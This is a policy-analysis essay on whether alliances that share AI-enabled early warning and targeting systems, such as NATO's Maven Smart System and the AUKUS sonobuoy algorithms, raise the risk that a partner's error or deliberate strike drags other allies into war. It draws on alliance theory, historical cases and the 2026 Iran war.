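# Entrapment risk when allies share AI-enabled targeting and early warning systems

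## What does it mean for an ally to be dragged into a war by a shared system?

Entrapment happens when an ally's action or interest draws a state into fighting it would otherwise have stayed out of. Abandonment happens when an ally fails to give support that a state needs. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credited both terms to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum and described the dilemma between them: firm support may encourage an ally to take risks, while weak support may lead it to doubt the alliance and leave. Stronger states usually worry more about entrapment and weaker ones about abandonment, but Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that a weaker ally must manage both dangers at once in a severe crisis.

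Allied armed forces increasingly connect their radars, satellites and drones to shared software that detects threats, proposes targets and warns of attack. An error in this software can reach several governments at once, and a partner that wants to strike can use the software to find targets. Few researchers have studied whether this makes entrapment more likely. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, an early study of AI in alliances, Lin-Greenberg (2020) warned that faster warfare would leave allies less time to debate and compromise, and that rivals could use AI to spread mistrust among them. Lin-Greenberg focused mainly on what makes it hard for allies to operate and decide together, rather than on how a single error might grow into a wider war. A hypothetical case helps explain that second problem.

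### An invented case

Four allied states pool their sensor data. One, the border state, has a frontier with the adversary. Another, the host state, is several hundred kilometres behind the frontier and lends an airfield to the alliance's surveillance drones. During a tense autumn, forty heavy vehicles leave an adversary garrison at night and drive towards the frontier. The border state runs the drone video through a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The vehicles are bridging trucks on an exercise, but the classifier labels them as rocket launchers moving into firing positions.

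The label appears on screens in all four capitals. The border state's commander has about ten minutes, believes an attack is coming and fires on the column. The adversary's leaders ordered only an exercise, so they see the attack as unprovoked. They retaliate with two missiles against the airfield the drone took off from. The host state has not fired at anyone, and its government had said all week that it wanted no part in a war.

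An early warning system uses sensors and analysis to show whether an enemy is preparing an attack or has begun one. The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding and identifying a target, through approval and attack, to assessing the result. In this story, one wrong label raised a false alarm, a warning of an attack that did not exist, and also supplied the coordinates for a strike.

The classifier is an AI decision-support system, software that analyses data and offers detections, predictions, targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Militaries were already using or planning such systems by 2020, when Lin-Greenberg cited Project Maven, an American programme that applies machine learning to drone video, and Japanese plans for patrol aircraft with software that identifies ships. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, distinguish decision support from automated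 self-defence, in which a machine calculates a response and carries it out, so that a state has in effect delegated the start of a war. With decision support, a human still makes the final judgement but may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Erskine and Miller also distinguish AI that helps select and engage targets on the battlefield from AI that informs a government's decision to go to war. In the invented case, the commander made what looked like a battlefield decision about some vehicles, but it was also the decision that started a war.

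### Three types of entrapment, and a poor fit

In *How to entrap your protector*, Onea (2025) defines entrapment broadly as any process through which one member of an alliance or partnership leads another to intervene militarily over issues it would not otherwise fight about. The host state's situation fits that definition if it now goes to war, but it fits poorly into the three types of entrapment that Onea distinguishes.

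In reverse entrapment, the stronger ally draws the weaker one into a war. The weaker state goes along because it hopes for a reward or fears that its protector will punish or desert it. The stronger state could fight without this help, but it wants legitimacy, logistical support, or a test of the other's loyalty.

Onea's next type combines entanglement with emboldenment. The protector intervenes because desertion would damage its credibility, or because the alliance has created interests and ties that it cannot abandon. The weaker ally counts on this and takes risks that it would not take alone. Economists call this pattern moral hazard, and *Dangerous allies* (Banka, 2025) repeats the usual comparison with insured motorists who drive less carefully.

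Onea's last type, classic entrapment, is a deliberate strategy. A weaker ally knows that its protector does not want to fight and manoeuvres it into fighting anyway, as Onea argues the Ottoman Empire did to Britain before the Crimean War. Onea distinguishes this from emboldenment by what the weaker ally expected. An emboldened ally assumes that its protector will rescue it automatically, while a scheming one expects a refusal and works to overcome it.

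Nobody in the invented case wanted to draw the host state in, which rules out both reverse and classic entrapment. Emboldenment comes closer because it also rests on a misperception, but in Onea's account that misperception concerns the protector's intentions, whereas the border state's commander was wrong about some trucks. He thought he was under attack and did not knowingly run a risk at his partners' expense. Emboldenment may still have contributed if he would have waited longer without three allies behind him, though his own account of his reasons would probably not settle whether it did.

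Some writers use "entanglement" and "entrapment" interchangeably. In the narrower sense, entanglement happens when a state is drawn into a conflict by a treaty obligation or concern for its reputation as an ally, whether or not its partner behaved recklessly. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), a review for the research institute RAND, distinguishes the terms and reserves entrapment for wars fought to defend an ally whom a commitment had emboldened to behave aggressively. A historian using that definition would exclude the invented case, because its cause was a bad label rather than an emboldened ally. Findings about how rare entrapment has been therefore depend partly on the researcher's definition.

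### Two routes to the same airfield

In the error route, a system errs and a partner acts on the error in good faith, as in the case so far. Suppose instead that the classifier correctly labels the vehicles as bridging trucks. The border state's government decides to destroy them anyway, perhaps to stop the exercise or because it thinks a war is coming and wants to start it on favorable terms. It takes the coordinates from the shared system, and the adversary's missiles hit the same airfield as before.

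This is the escalation route, in which a partner chooses to escalate and uses shared data or targets to do so. Onea's types fit it much better, since the border state may be emboldened or scheming. The remedies differ too. A more accurate classifier would have prevented the mistaken war but made the deliberate one easier to fight. A caveat, which is a restriction a state places on the use of its data or forces, might have stopped the deliberate strike if the border state respected it. It would have done less against the mistaken strike, because a rule that permits the use of shared data in self-defence also permits it for someone who sincerely but wrongly believes he is defending himself.

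In a real crisis, a flawed warning and a government's existing inclination to strike could both contribute to the decision to attack. A government already inclined to strike will not look hard for flaws in a warning that justifies it, and its allies might never learn whether that inclination came before the warning.

### The chain of probabilities

For the error route to end in entrapment, five things must happen in order. An error occurs, people accept it, a partner acts on it, the adversary answers against the alliance, and another ally joins the fighting. The probability of the whole sequence is the product

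P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The table lists the factors, with ways in which sharing a system could plausibly push each of them down or up.

| Link | What happens | Sharing could lower it if | Sharing could raise it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ Error | The system produces a wrong warning or target | another ally's sensor corrects the mistake | one ally's bad data enters the common picture |
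| p₂ Acceptance | People believe the output | a partner's analysts dispute it | one label on four screens looks like four confirmations |
| p₃ Action | A partner fires | partners press for delay | more commanders hold the coordinates |
| p₄ Reply | The adversary answers against the alliance | a united alliance deters a reply | the adversary blames whoever supplied the data |
| p₅ Joining | Another ally enters the fighting | shared records expose the original mistake | losses on its own soil demand an answer |

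Suppose, as a made-up example, that the five probabilities in one tense episode are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.002, or one chance in 500. If commanders adopt a rule against firing on a single unconfirmed warning, and this lowers p₃ from 0.1 to 0.01, the product falls to one in 5,000, even though the software has not improved. A low probability at any other link would also keep the product small.

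In a second case, the allies pool their sensors, and cross-checking halves the error rate, so p₁ drops to 0.1. But staff trust the pooled picture more than they trusted their own, so p₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With the other figures unchanged, the product is 0.0016, a modest improvement. If pooling also puts the target in front of more commanders and doubles p₃ to 0.2, the product becomes 0.0032, which is worse than before the allies shared anything. A test of the classifier alone would still have shown a clear improvement, because it would have measured only p₁.

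Even when the probabilities multiply to a small risk of war per episode, that risk can still matter over many episodes. At 0.002 per episode, the chance of at least one war in a hundred independent episodes is about 18 per cent.

The conditions under which each factor is estimated matter as much as the multiplication. An acceptance rate measured in a quiet exercise would probably understate p₂ in a crisis, because staff who already expect an attack are likely to believe a warning of one more readily. One cause can also change several factors at once. The compressed decision time that worried Lin-Greenberg would leave a commander less time to check the label, and partners less time to object or to decide whether the quarrel is theirs. But Lin-Greenberg also suggested that leaders who cannot see how a system reached its conclusion may lack confidence in it, which would lower p₂. Closeness between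 allies can also reduce the risk of entrapment. Banka reviews scholars who hold that regular consultation and shared information let allies monitor and restrain each other. On that view, allies may be able to use the same connection that spreads a false alarm to restrain each other, which would lower p₃.

The escalation route starts at the third link because it does not require an error or anyone to believe one. Its probability is the chance that a partner chooses to attack using shared data, multiplied by the chances of the last two steps. Reducing p₁ and p₂ therefore does not lower it.

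Neither product isolates the effect of sharing. The border state has its own cameras and might have made the same mistake, or provoked the same conflict, without the shared system. The effect of sharing is the risk with the shared system minus the risk without it, which could be negative.

### What Articles 4 and 5 require

The last link depends partly on treaty. Suppose the four states belong to NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European countries. Article 4 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in 1949, requires members to consult whenever any of them believes a member's territorial integrity, political independence or security is threatened. The article sets no deadline for the talks and does not forbid a member to fire first and consult afterwards. Members had invoked Article 4 nine times by late September 2025, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025).

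Under Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause, members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all, and each promises to help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This wording deliberately leaves the choice with each government. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) recounts that the European negotiators wanted American forces to deploy automatically, and that the United States declined to promise this. Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes, which in some countries include a vote in parliament.

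The allies have a duty to assist only if a member has suffered an armed attack, which they assess in good faith and case by case, and that member requests collective action or consents to it. Missiles that hit the host state's airfield would land within the territory that Article 6 covers. The allies would still have to debate whether the strike was an armed attack under Article 5, since the border state had fired first and the article has no clause about a member that opens fire by mistake. The host state could also decline to ask for help.

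In practice, the promise has been flexible. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members then agreed on eight measures, including more intelligence sharing, overflight rights, access to ports and readiness to send radar aircraft, but none committed a member to combat. After three Russian missiles fell in Poland on 20 November 2026, the alliance was still working out a response on 1 December, ABC News reported in *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026).

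So Article 5 does not by itself bring the other allies into the war, though concern for their reputation might. The host state is in a worse position because the adversary has already brought the war to its territory, whatever the treaty says. Japan had a similar fear in the late 1950s. As Peh and colleagues relate, it hosted American bases that might have drawn it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and its security treaty gave it no way to influence what the United States did.

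## How often have alliances drawn states into wars they would have avoided?

The war Japan feared never happened. Few such fears have come true, at least among states with written alliance treaties, and scholars disagree about why. Some think the danger was always small, while others think governments have kept it small by writing treaties carefully and bargaining hard, which takes more time than the border state's commander had.

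### Snyder's dilemma

In Snyder's theory, a government that backs an ally in a dispute also sends a message to the adversary. Firm support may deter an adversary that wants to expand but provoke one that only feels threatened. The government therefore has to deter the adversary without provoking it, and it also has to restrain its ally without alienating it. A vague commitment gives it more bargaining power over the ally, while an explicit one gives it more over the adversary.

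The risk of entrapment depends a lot on how much each state needs the other. A state that depends heavily on its ally has more reason to fear abandonment and finds it harder to refuse support when the ally takes risks. Dependence can be direct, when a state needs its ally's military help, or indirect, when it has a strategic interest in keeping the ally out of an enemy's hands. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on American forces, while the United States depended indirectly on Western Europe because it wanted to contain Soviet power.

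Shared interests reduce the danger, since an ally cannot entrap a state that would have fought over the issue anyway. But Peh and colleagues, drawing on Snyder's later work, point out that even allies facing the same opponent may have different stakes in a particular quarrel.

Snyder's later work, *Alliance politics*, examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in the last years before the First World War, faced a severe form of the dilemma. According to Snyder's 1984 article, Grey realised that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he feared that both partners would desert Britain if he loosened them. In 1914 he eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether Grey could have averted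 the war by taking a clear stance either way.

Snyder thought the dilemma was worse in a world of several comparable powers, where a disappointed ally can change sides, than during the Cold War, when Western Europe had no other alliance to join.

### Why protection might embolden an ally

Under the moral hazard argument, a promise meant to prevent a war could help cause one. Benson (2012), in *Time Consistency and Entrapment*, describes a protected leader who provokes an adversary because allies will share the burden of any war that follows.

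An ally's help can lead a state to risk a war it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a state would gain G from taking a hard line with its neighbour, the hard line has a probability p of causing a war, and the state would lose C if it fought that war alone. Without an ally, it takes the hard line only if G is greater than pC. If an ally's help reduces the state's share of the loss to a fraction s, it takes the hard line whenever G is greater than psC. With made-up values of G = 10, p = 0.2 and C = 100, the expected loss from acting alone is 20, so the state holds back. If its ally's help cuts its share to 40 per cent, the expected loss falls to 8 and the hard line becomes worthwhile.

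The ally can try to prevent this by promising help only if the state did not provoke the war. The state then bears the full loss from a war it provokes, and that loss of 20 again exceeds the gain of 10. Benson treats alliance commitments as contracts that leaders design with this problem in mind. Priebe and colleagues provide some evidence that the design works. They report that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts, although an American alliance could still lead a particular state to adopt risky policies.

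Critics of American alliances, as Banka describes their argument, say that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are too hawkish towards Russia because they expect the United States to rescue them whatever they do. This charge of moral hazard is hard to prove, because a small state next to a large and hostile one has reasons to be hawkish with or without a protector.

### What the sceptics counted

In 2011 the political scientist Tongfi Kim argued that alliances entangle states but seldom entrap them. One reason, which Peh and colleagues summarise from Kim's later work, is that strong states can both prevent entrapment and refuse it. For example, a state can specify in the treaty which events oblige it to fight, and stay out when something else happens. Onea, who thinks sceptics of entrapment go too far, gives the example of Russia, which declined to fight for Armenia against Azerbaijan in autumn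 2020 because its treaty with Armenia covered only Armenian territory and the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh.

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, went through every American military conflict since 1948, when the United States signed its first peacetime alliance, and asked how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. Over 65 years, in which the country had more than 60 formal allies, Beckley found only five apparent cases of entanglement:

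- the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954
- the Vietnam War
- the intervention in Bosnia in the 1990s
- the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96
- the intervention in Kosovo in the 1990s

Beckley considered even these cases doubtful. In each one, the United States had other important motives, or limited its support, or its allies held it back, or it deterred both sides from going further. In some, several of these factors applied.

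In at least four of the same conflicts, alliances prevented the United States from escalating. In another seven, it broke a security commitment, restrained an ally from attacking, or did both. American leaders were often the ones urging reluctant allies to fight. Beckley therefore blames American overreach mainly on what the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", the habit of defining national interests too broadly and exaggerating foreign threats.

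Priebe and colleagues, who reviewed existing studies for RAND, were less reassuring. They concluded that entanglement had helped bring the United States into three wars (Korea, Vietnam and Libya) and two Taiwan Strait crises that stopped short of war. American leaders wanted to protect their reputation for keeping commitments, or had come to treat an ally's interests as their own. Entanglement was not the only cause in any of these cases.

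The two lists differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Beckley looked for the influence of formal commitments, and the United States had no treaty obligation to South Korea when it intervened there in 1950. Priebe and colleagues included partnerships without treaties. They defined entrapment narrowly, requiring an emboldened ally, and found that scholars had identified no American war that met this definition. They called for more research on how common entanglement is and how much it matters.

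### What a count of wars leaves out

Five doubtful cases in 65 years average one every thirteen years, and one of the five was Vietnam. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner as saying that Vietnam seems "a pretty big exception", and adds that allies and clients have drawn the United States into conflicts several times since 1945. If a single case can do as much harm as Vietnam did, the rate of war per ally is a poor measure of the harm.

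A study of conflicts also leaves out crises that ended peacefully. Beckley acknowledges this and thinks it biases the sample against him, because a successful effort to restrain an ally usually leaves no war to study. But the omitted cases could also include evidence against him, such as crises in which an ally brought its protector to the edge of war before the adversary backed down. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* discusses such a crisis from 1958, when China shelled the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu and threatened to invade. The United States had kept its commitment vague so that Taiwan could not drag it into a war, but vagueness gave it less protection than it had hoped, because leaders may also fight out of fear that inaction will damage their credibility.

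Some critics argue that allies exert most of their influence long before any decision to fight. An ally can exaggerate a common threat or worsen relations with a neighbour until its protector sees the ally's interests as its own. The protector then goes to war believing that it chose to, and a researcher who reads its leaders' papers will attribute the war to national interest and miss the ally's influence. This objection is difficult to answer but also difficult to test, since allies often share interests without such influence.

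Peh and colleagues quote the scholar Alexander Lanoszka, who holds that entrapment is rare "precisely because" states worry about it and take measures against it. If so, the low number of past cases reflects how well those measures worked, and it would not be a reliable guide to a crisis in which governments had no time to use them.

### How the Ottomans brought in Britain

Onea's study of the Crimean War documents a weaker state deliberately drawing a stronger one into a war, the kind of case sceptics say is missing. The study uses records of the Ottoman Grand Council's debates, translated from Ottoman for the first time.

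In February 1853 a Russian envoy arrived in Istanbul and demanded the right to protect the Ottoman Empire's Orthodox Christians, about 12 million people, or about a third of its population. The Ottomans refused, and in June Russia occupied the principalities of Moldavia and Wallachia. Britain cared mainly about keeping Russia away from the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and its government did not consider the occupation a reason for war.

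The Ottoman foreign minister, Mustafa Reshid Pasha, knew this. He also knew that his country would probably lose if it fought alone, since it could field about 82,000 regular troops on the Danube and 100,000 irregulars against 300,000 to 400,000 Russians. He therefore sought to "lure in" the great powers and "take them to war".

According to Onea, the Ottomans drew Britain into the Crimean War by alternating between concessions and escalation. Instead of rejecting a compromise that the great powers had drafted in July 1853, they asked for changes that Russia was certain to refuse. They declared war in September but delayed the fighting. British newspapers took their side, which made it harder at each step for the British government to withdraw. In November the Russian navy destroyed an Ottoman flotilla in the harbour of Sinope, killing about 4,000 of its 4,200 sailors, which outraged the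 British press. In January 1854 the British fleet entered the Black Sea, and Russia treated this as an act of war.

Reshid's words are good evidence of intent, and Onea quotes the British prime minister, Lord Aberdeen, complaining that the Ottomans had drawn Britain in "step by step". The suggestion that the Ottomans deliberately sacrificed the flotilla is weaker, because it rests mainly on the fleet's orders not to fire first and its failure to leave harbour when it could. Britain also had its own rivalry with Russia. One case cannot show how common the strategy is, and Onea lists many later American interventions as possible examples but says researchers still need to test them.

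The case does expose a gap in the sceptics' argument. Britain had no alliance treaty with the Ottomans until March 1854, after its fleet had entered the Black Sea. For years it had only spoken of preserving the empire's "integrity and independence", without saying where its support would end. A treaty can specify when a protector may stay out of a war. Without one, the protector has no text to cite and may notice how far it has gone only when retreat has become humiliating. Onea therefore expects deliberate entrapment to work best in informal partnerships with a state whose territory or resources are vital to the protector.

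Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, raises a related concern about "quasi-allies", states that the United States supports but has not promised to defend. Such a state may wrongly believe it has American protection and be emboldened to provoke its enemies. A study of only formal allies would exclude such cases.

### The weaker ally's view

Most of this debate concerns the United States or another great power. Peh and colleagues studied a weaker ally, South Korea, during three crises in which the United States, its protector, considered attacking North Korea (1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18). South Korea could not simply refuse to take part, because North Korea could respond to an American strike by attacking South Korean territory, and because South Korea did not have full command of its own forces in wartime.

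South Korean governments argued against force, privately and publicly, while reassuring the United States of their loyalty. They also sought help from other countries and offered North Korea reasons to negotiate. In 1994 South Korea opposed bringing in American reinforcements quickly, and it later agreed to pay most of the costs of the deal that ended the crisis. In the second nuclear crisis it sent troops to Iraq, partly to keep its influence in Washington, and offered the North two million kilowatts of electricity if it gave up its nuclear weapons. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in insisted that nobody should take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent, or at least without consulting it first.

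None of the crises ended in war, but South Korea may not deserve most of the credit. Peh and colleagues note that former president Jimmy Carter's visit to North Korea, American fears about the consequences of war and North Korea's own calculations all mattered in 1994. They chose their cases to see whether the theory was plausible, and did not include a crisis in which a weaker ally tried these methods and failed. Their evidence is more useful for showing what restraint involves. It took months of meetings, and one South Korean official reportedly called the American national security adviser on as many as 20 days in one month.

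### Did Israel draw the United States into war with Iran?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Two days later the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave reporters an explanation that sounded like entrapment. He said the administration had known that Israel was going to attack and that this would "precipitate an attack against American forces", so it struck first to reduce American casualties. AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Iran had told its field commanders to respond automatically against American forces. That would be pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to act.

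The Intercept (2026) took this as an admission that Israel had forced the United States into the war. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Iran had posed a threat to Israel but no imminent threat to the United States (Roll Call, *Trump claims he forced Israel into Iran war, contradicting Rubio's account*, 2026). He warned that if a threat to Israel counted as an imminent threat to the United States, the country was in "uncharted territory".

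President Trump rejected Rubio's account the next day. Asked whether Israel had forced his hand, he replied, "No, I might have forced their hand", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of his meeting with the German chancellor. He said negotiations with Iran were going badly and he thought Iran was about to attack first. Newsday reported that Rubio then echoed the president and called the decision independent of Israel.

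Rubio's original remarks were less clear than the first headlines suggested. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* reported that he had also said "this had to happen no matter what". Philip Klein, an editor at the conservative magazine National Review, told critics they were confusing "Why?" with "Why now?". On that reading, Trump already wanted the war, and Israel's plan determined when it began.

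Kurtzer and Miller (2026) take a similar view in *The Problem With the Idea That Netanyahu Made Trump Attack Iran*. Both are Middle East specialists, and Kurtzer is a former American ambassador to Israel. They accept that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, may have determined the timing, but hold Trump alone responsible for the American decision. Trump had encouraged Iranian protesters in January and sent the largest American force to the region since the second Iraq war. His envoys told him that the talks had no chance, although Omani and British participants in the final round thought an agreement was likely. Netanyahu's call on 23 February, with intelligence about where Iran's leaders would meet, may have made an early attack more attractive, but the American force was already in place.

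Everyone who has given an account had an interest in it. Rubio needed a reason for acting without a vote in Congress, Trump did not want to look like a follower, and the Israeli officials who told Axios that Netanyahu would not have struck without Trump's approval had reason to play down their own influence. The military build-up is better evidence than their statements because it came before the argument about blame. It is not conclusive, since a government can also send ships to gain leverage in negotiations, but it fits badly with the idea that an ally surprised a reluctant president.

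An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Rubio (2025), in *Statement from Secretary of State Marco Rubio*, called the attack "unilateral", said that the United States was not involved and warned Iran not to target Americans. The risk of retaliation existed then too, yet it did not lead the United States to strike first. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, but the initial refusal to take part still shows that an Israeli attack did not automatically require an American one.

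Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines Rubio's claim as a legal argument. A state that strikes first in self-defence must normally predict what one opponent will do, but Rubio's argument requires predicting both that Israel will attack and that Iran will respond against American forces. If a government is 80 per cent sure that its partner will attack, and 70 per cent sure that the adversary would then retaliate against that government, the chance of both is only 56 per cent. The article also argues that a state cannot plead self-defence against the result of an attack that it helped plan or could have stopped. According to the article, the United States and Israel had planned the operation together for months.

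On the available evidence, Israel probably influenced when the United States went to war more than whether it did. That would not be entrapment in Onea's sense, because the United States would probably have fought anyway. It might still deserve attention as a lesser form of entrapment, because a few more weeks of talks could have changed the outcome. The partnership is also the type Onea considers most dangerous, because no treaty obliges the United States to defend Israel or says when it need not. Even without treaty limits, the United States could refuse Israel. Axios reported that Trump had repeatedly restrained Netanyahu during the previous year.

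The war also reached countries that had not joined the attack. Iran struck Oman although it had taken no part, according to Just Security. In early June, a strike on Kuwait's airport killed one person and injured 63, according to SBS's *Iran war is over, Rubio says, as strikes continue*. The host state in the invented case is in a position closer to that of Oman and Kuwait than to that of the United States.

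### What the record can say about error

Almost all of these cases involved deliberate policy choices. Reshid wanted Britain in the war, and American presidents decided to protect their credibility in Vietnam and Kosovo. Even when leaders misjudged an ally or an enemy, they did so over weeks or months. None of the studies was designed to count wars that began because an ally misread a sensor, so their low totals cannot be used to estimate how often that would happen.

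The moral hazard calculation does not help much here either. A commander who believes that rockets are about to hit his troops is not weighing the gain from a hard line against his share of the losses. An alliance promise that excludes wars his own side provokes might make him more cautious in general, but it gives him little guidance when he sincerely thinks the other side has started the war.

The record is more useful for the last link in the chain, another ally's decision to join. States have often refused, delayed or limited their help, and nothing prevents them from doing so after a mistaken attack. But these choices took time. Eleven months passed between the Russian envoy's arrival in Istanbul and the British fleet's entry into the Black Sea, and South Korea's second crisis lasted for years. During the 2017–18 crisis, officials in Washington did fear that war could come faster. Peh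 and colleagues mention their worry that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

An escape clause also depends on facts. A government that has promised to help only against an unprovoked attack must find out whether the attack was provoked. In the invented case, the other allies would have no duty to fight, because the border state fired first, at an exercise. But they would be looking at the same shared picture as the border state's commander, which would show forty rocket launchers moving into firing positions until somebody corrected the label.

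## What do allies share today?

Another ally that had received only forty red symbols on a map would have no evidence with which to correct that label. If it had also received the drone video, its analysts might notice the folded bridge sections on the trucks.

### Five levels of sharing

Allies can share information, the software that interprets it, or permission to use force. The table divides such sharing into five levels, with the bridging trucks as an example.

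| Level | What the partner receives | What it can still check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The drone video | What the vehicles are, using its own analysts or software | That the video shows the right place and time and nobody altered it |
| Detections and tracks | "Forty rocket launchers", with position, speed and direction | Whether its own sensors show the same thing | The identification |
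| The model | The classifier itself | How often it errs on images the partner already knows | That it will do as well on things missing from the test |
| Recommendations | A proposal to strike the column with a particular weapon | Whether the strike is lawful and fits its own orders | The evidence, unless its provenance (the record of source, sensor and model) comes too |
| Authority to act | An arrangement by which one state's detection sets off another's weapon | The rules and the test results, in advance | Each individual detection |

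Raw data lets a partner check the most, but checking takes people and time. A small state might receive hours of video every day and have nobody to watch it. States also hesitate to share raw data because it can reveal how good their sensors are. A detection is quicker to send and reveals less, but the partner who receives it also inherits the sender's judgment of what the object was.

A partner that receives the model can test it thoroughly in peacetime. But if both states run it on the same video, their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct, because they would probably make the same mistake.

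### Missile warning

Under the longest-running arrangements, allies share detections and tracks. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. The United States works out where the missile came from and roughly where it will land, and passes the result to selected allies. It gave Israel such warnings of Iraqi missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. An ally with a suitable radar can check the warning a few minutes later by looking for the missile, but an ally without one has to decide whether to trust the warning without that check.

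In the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), Canada also helps to assess warnings. The two countries formalised this binational command in 1958. An American general commands it, a Canadian is the deputy, and the commander answers to both governments. Joint staffing lets Canadian officers question a warning before NORAD passes it on, though it did not prevent false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Canada declined in 2005 to join the American missile defence system, so the two countries shared warnings but not the decision to fire an interceptor.

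On 19 December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea began exchanging warning data on North Korean missiles in real time. South Korean radars are closer to the launch sites, while Japanese radars have a better view of the later part of a flight towards Japan. Each country can therefore fill gaps in what the other sees, and operators have reason to doubt a track that appears in only one country's data.

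None of these governments has confirmed that AI decides whether a launch is real. The three countries did not mention AI when they announced their exchange, but Canada's 2022 plan for modernising NORAD included machine learning to help commanders decide faster.

A missile in flight is also easier to interpret than most military activity. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore research school, gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan could report the ships and aircraft, but governments could not tell whether China was sending a political signal, deterring somebody or preparing to fight. A partner that receives accurate tracks of such an exercise has the same problem.

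### Algorithms for hunting submarines

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the partners in the AUKUS security pact, have gone as far as sharing AI algorithms. In December 2023, their defence ministers announced that the three countries would use common algorithms on systems including the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three fly. The algorithms process sound from sonobuoys, floating sensors dropped from aircraft into the sea to listen for submarines. Using the same algorithms allows each country's aircraft to analyse data from the others' buoys.

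The governments themselves have announced that AI is involved here, but they have published much less about how well it works. RSIS also mentions AUKUS trials in 2024 under a separate programme for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

Each partner could test the algorithms on recordings of its own submarines, whose positions it knows. Testing them on a new Chinese or Russian submarine that nobody has recorded would be harder. If the software mistook another sound for a submarine, all three navies might make the same mistake, although a crew could still drop more buoys or listen to the recording before acting.

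### The Maven Smart System NATO

The Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) handles many more types of information. It is a version of software that the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. NATO finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 and did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy it without competing bids, in a process that took only six months. By then Maven was already active in nine member countries.

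"Maven" can refer to the original Project Maven software for analysing drone video, which still exists, or to the Maven Smart System, which grew out of it in 2021. The Maven Smart System brings data from many classified and public sources into one searchable database. As Breaking Defense explains, a staff officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary or social-media reports of unrest without searching several incompatible systems. Users can add their own tools, but all of them work from the same data.

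NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) confirms that MSS NATO uses AI. The software can run any AI model, including models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and NATO plans to add more. The announcement does not give the models' versions or describe what each one does, but it reports that the software automated parts of the exercise script and the opposing force's responses during Steadfast Deterrence, a 2026 exercise.

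It is less clear whether NATO's version proposes targets. The American version reportedly does. US Central Command used it with Claude, a model from Anthropic, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a War on the Rocks analysis that DeCamp (2026) quotes in *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing ‘Kill Web’ Across NATO’s Eastern Flank*, an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com. NATO did not claim this for MSS NATO in its announcement. But Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said his team was moving to "connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. A kill chain is much the same as a targeting cycle, so recommending targets to several allies at once is at least a plausible aim.

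On 22 June 2026 MSS NATO reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network, for real missions as well as exercises. Trade publications have described its status differently. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* left out "technical", while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still wrote of "initial operating capability" on 30 November. The word "technical" probably explains the difference. NATO's communications agency had confirmed that the software met the military's requirements, which does not mean every headquarters had started to rely on it.

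Forces News reports that all 32 members have access to the software, which is available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that plans and runs its operations. NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation. David said the generals and admirals supported it, but many officers of his own rank preferred to keep using PowerPoint. Their reluctance may slow NATO down, but an officer who still compares separate reports by hand might catch an error that the common database has spread.

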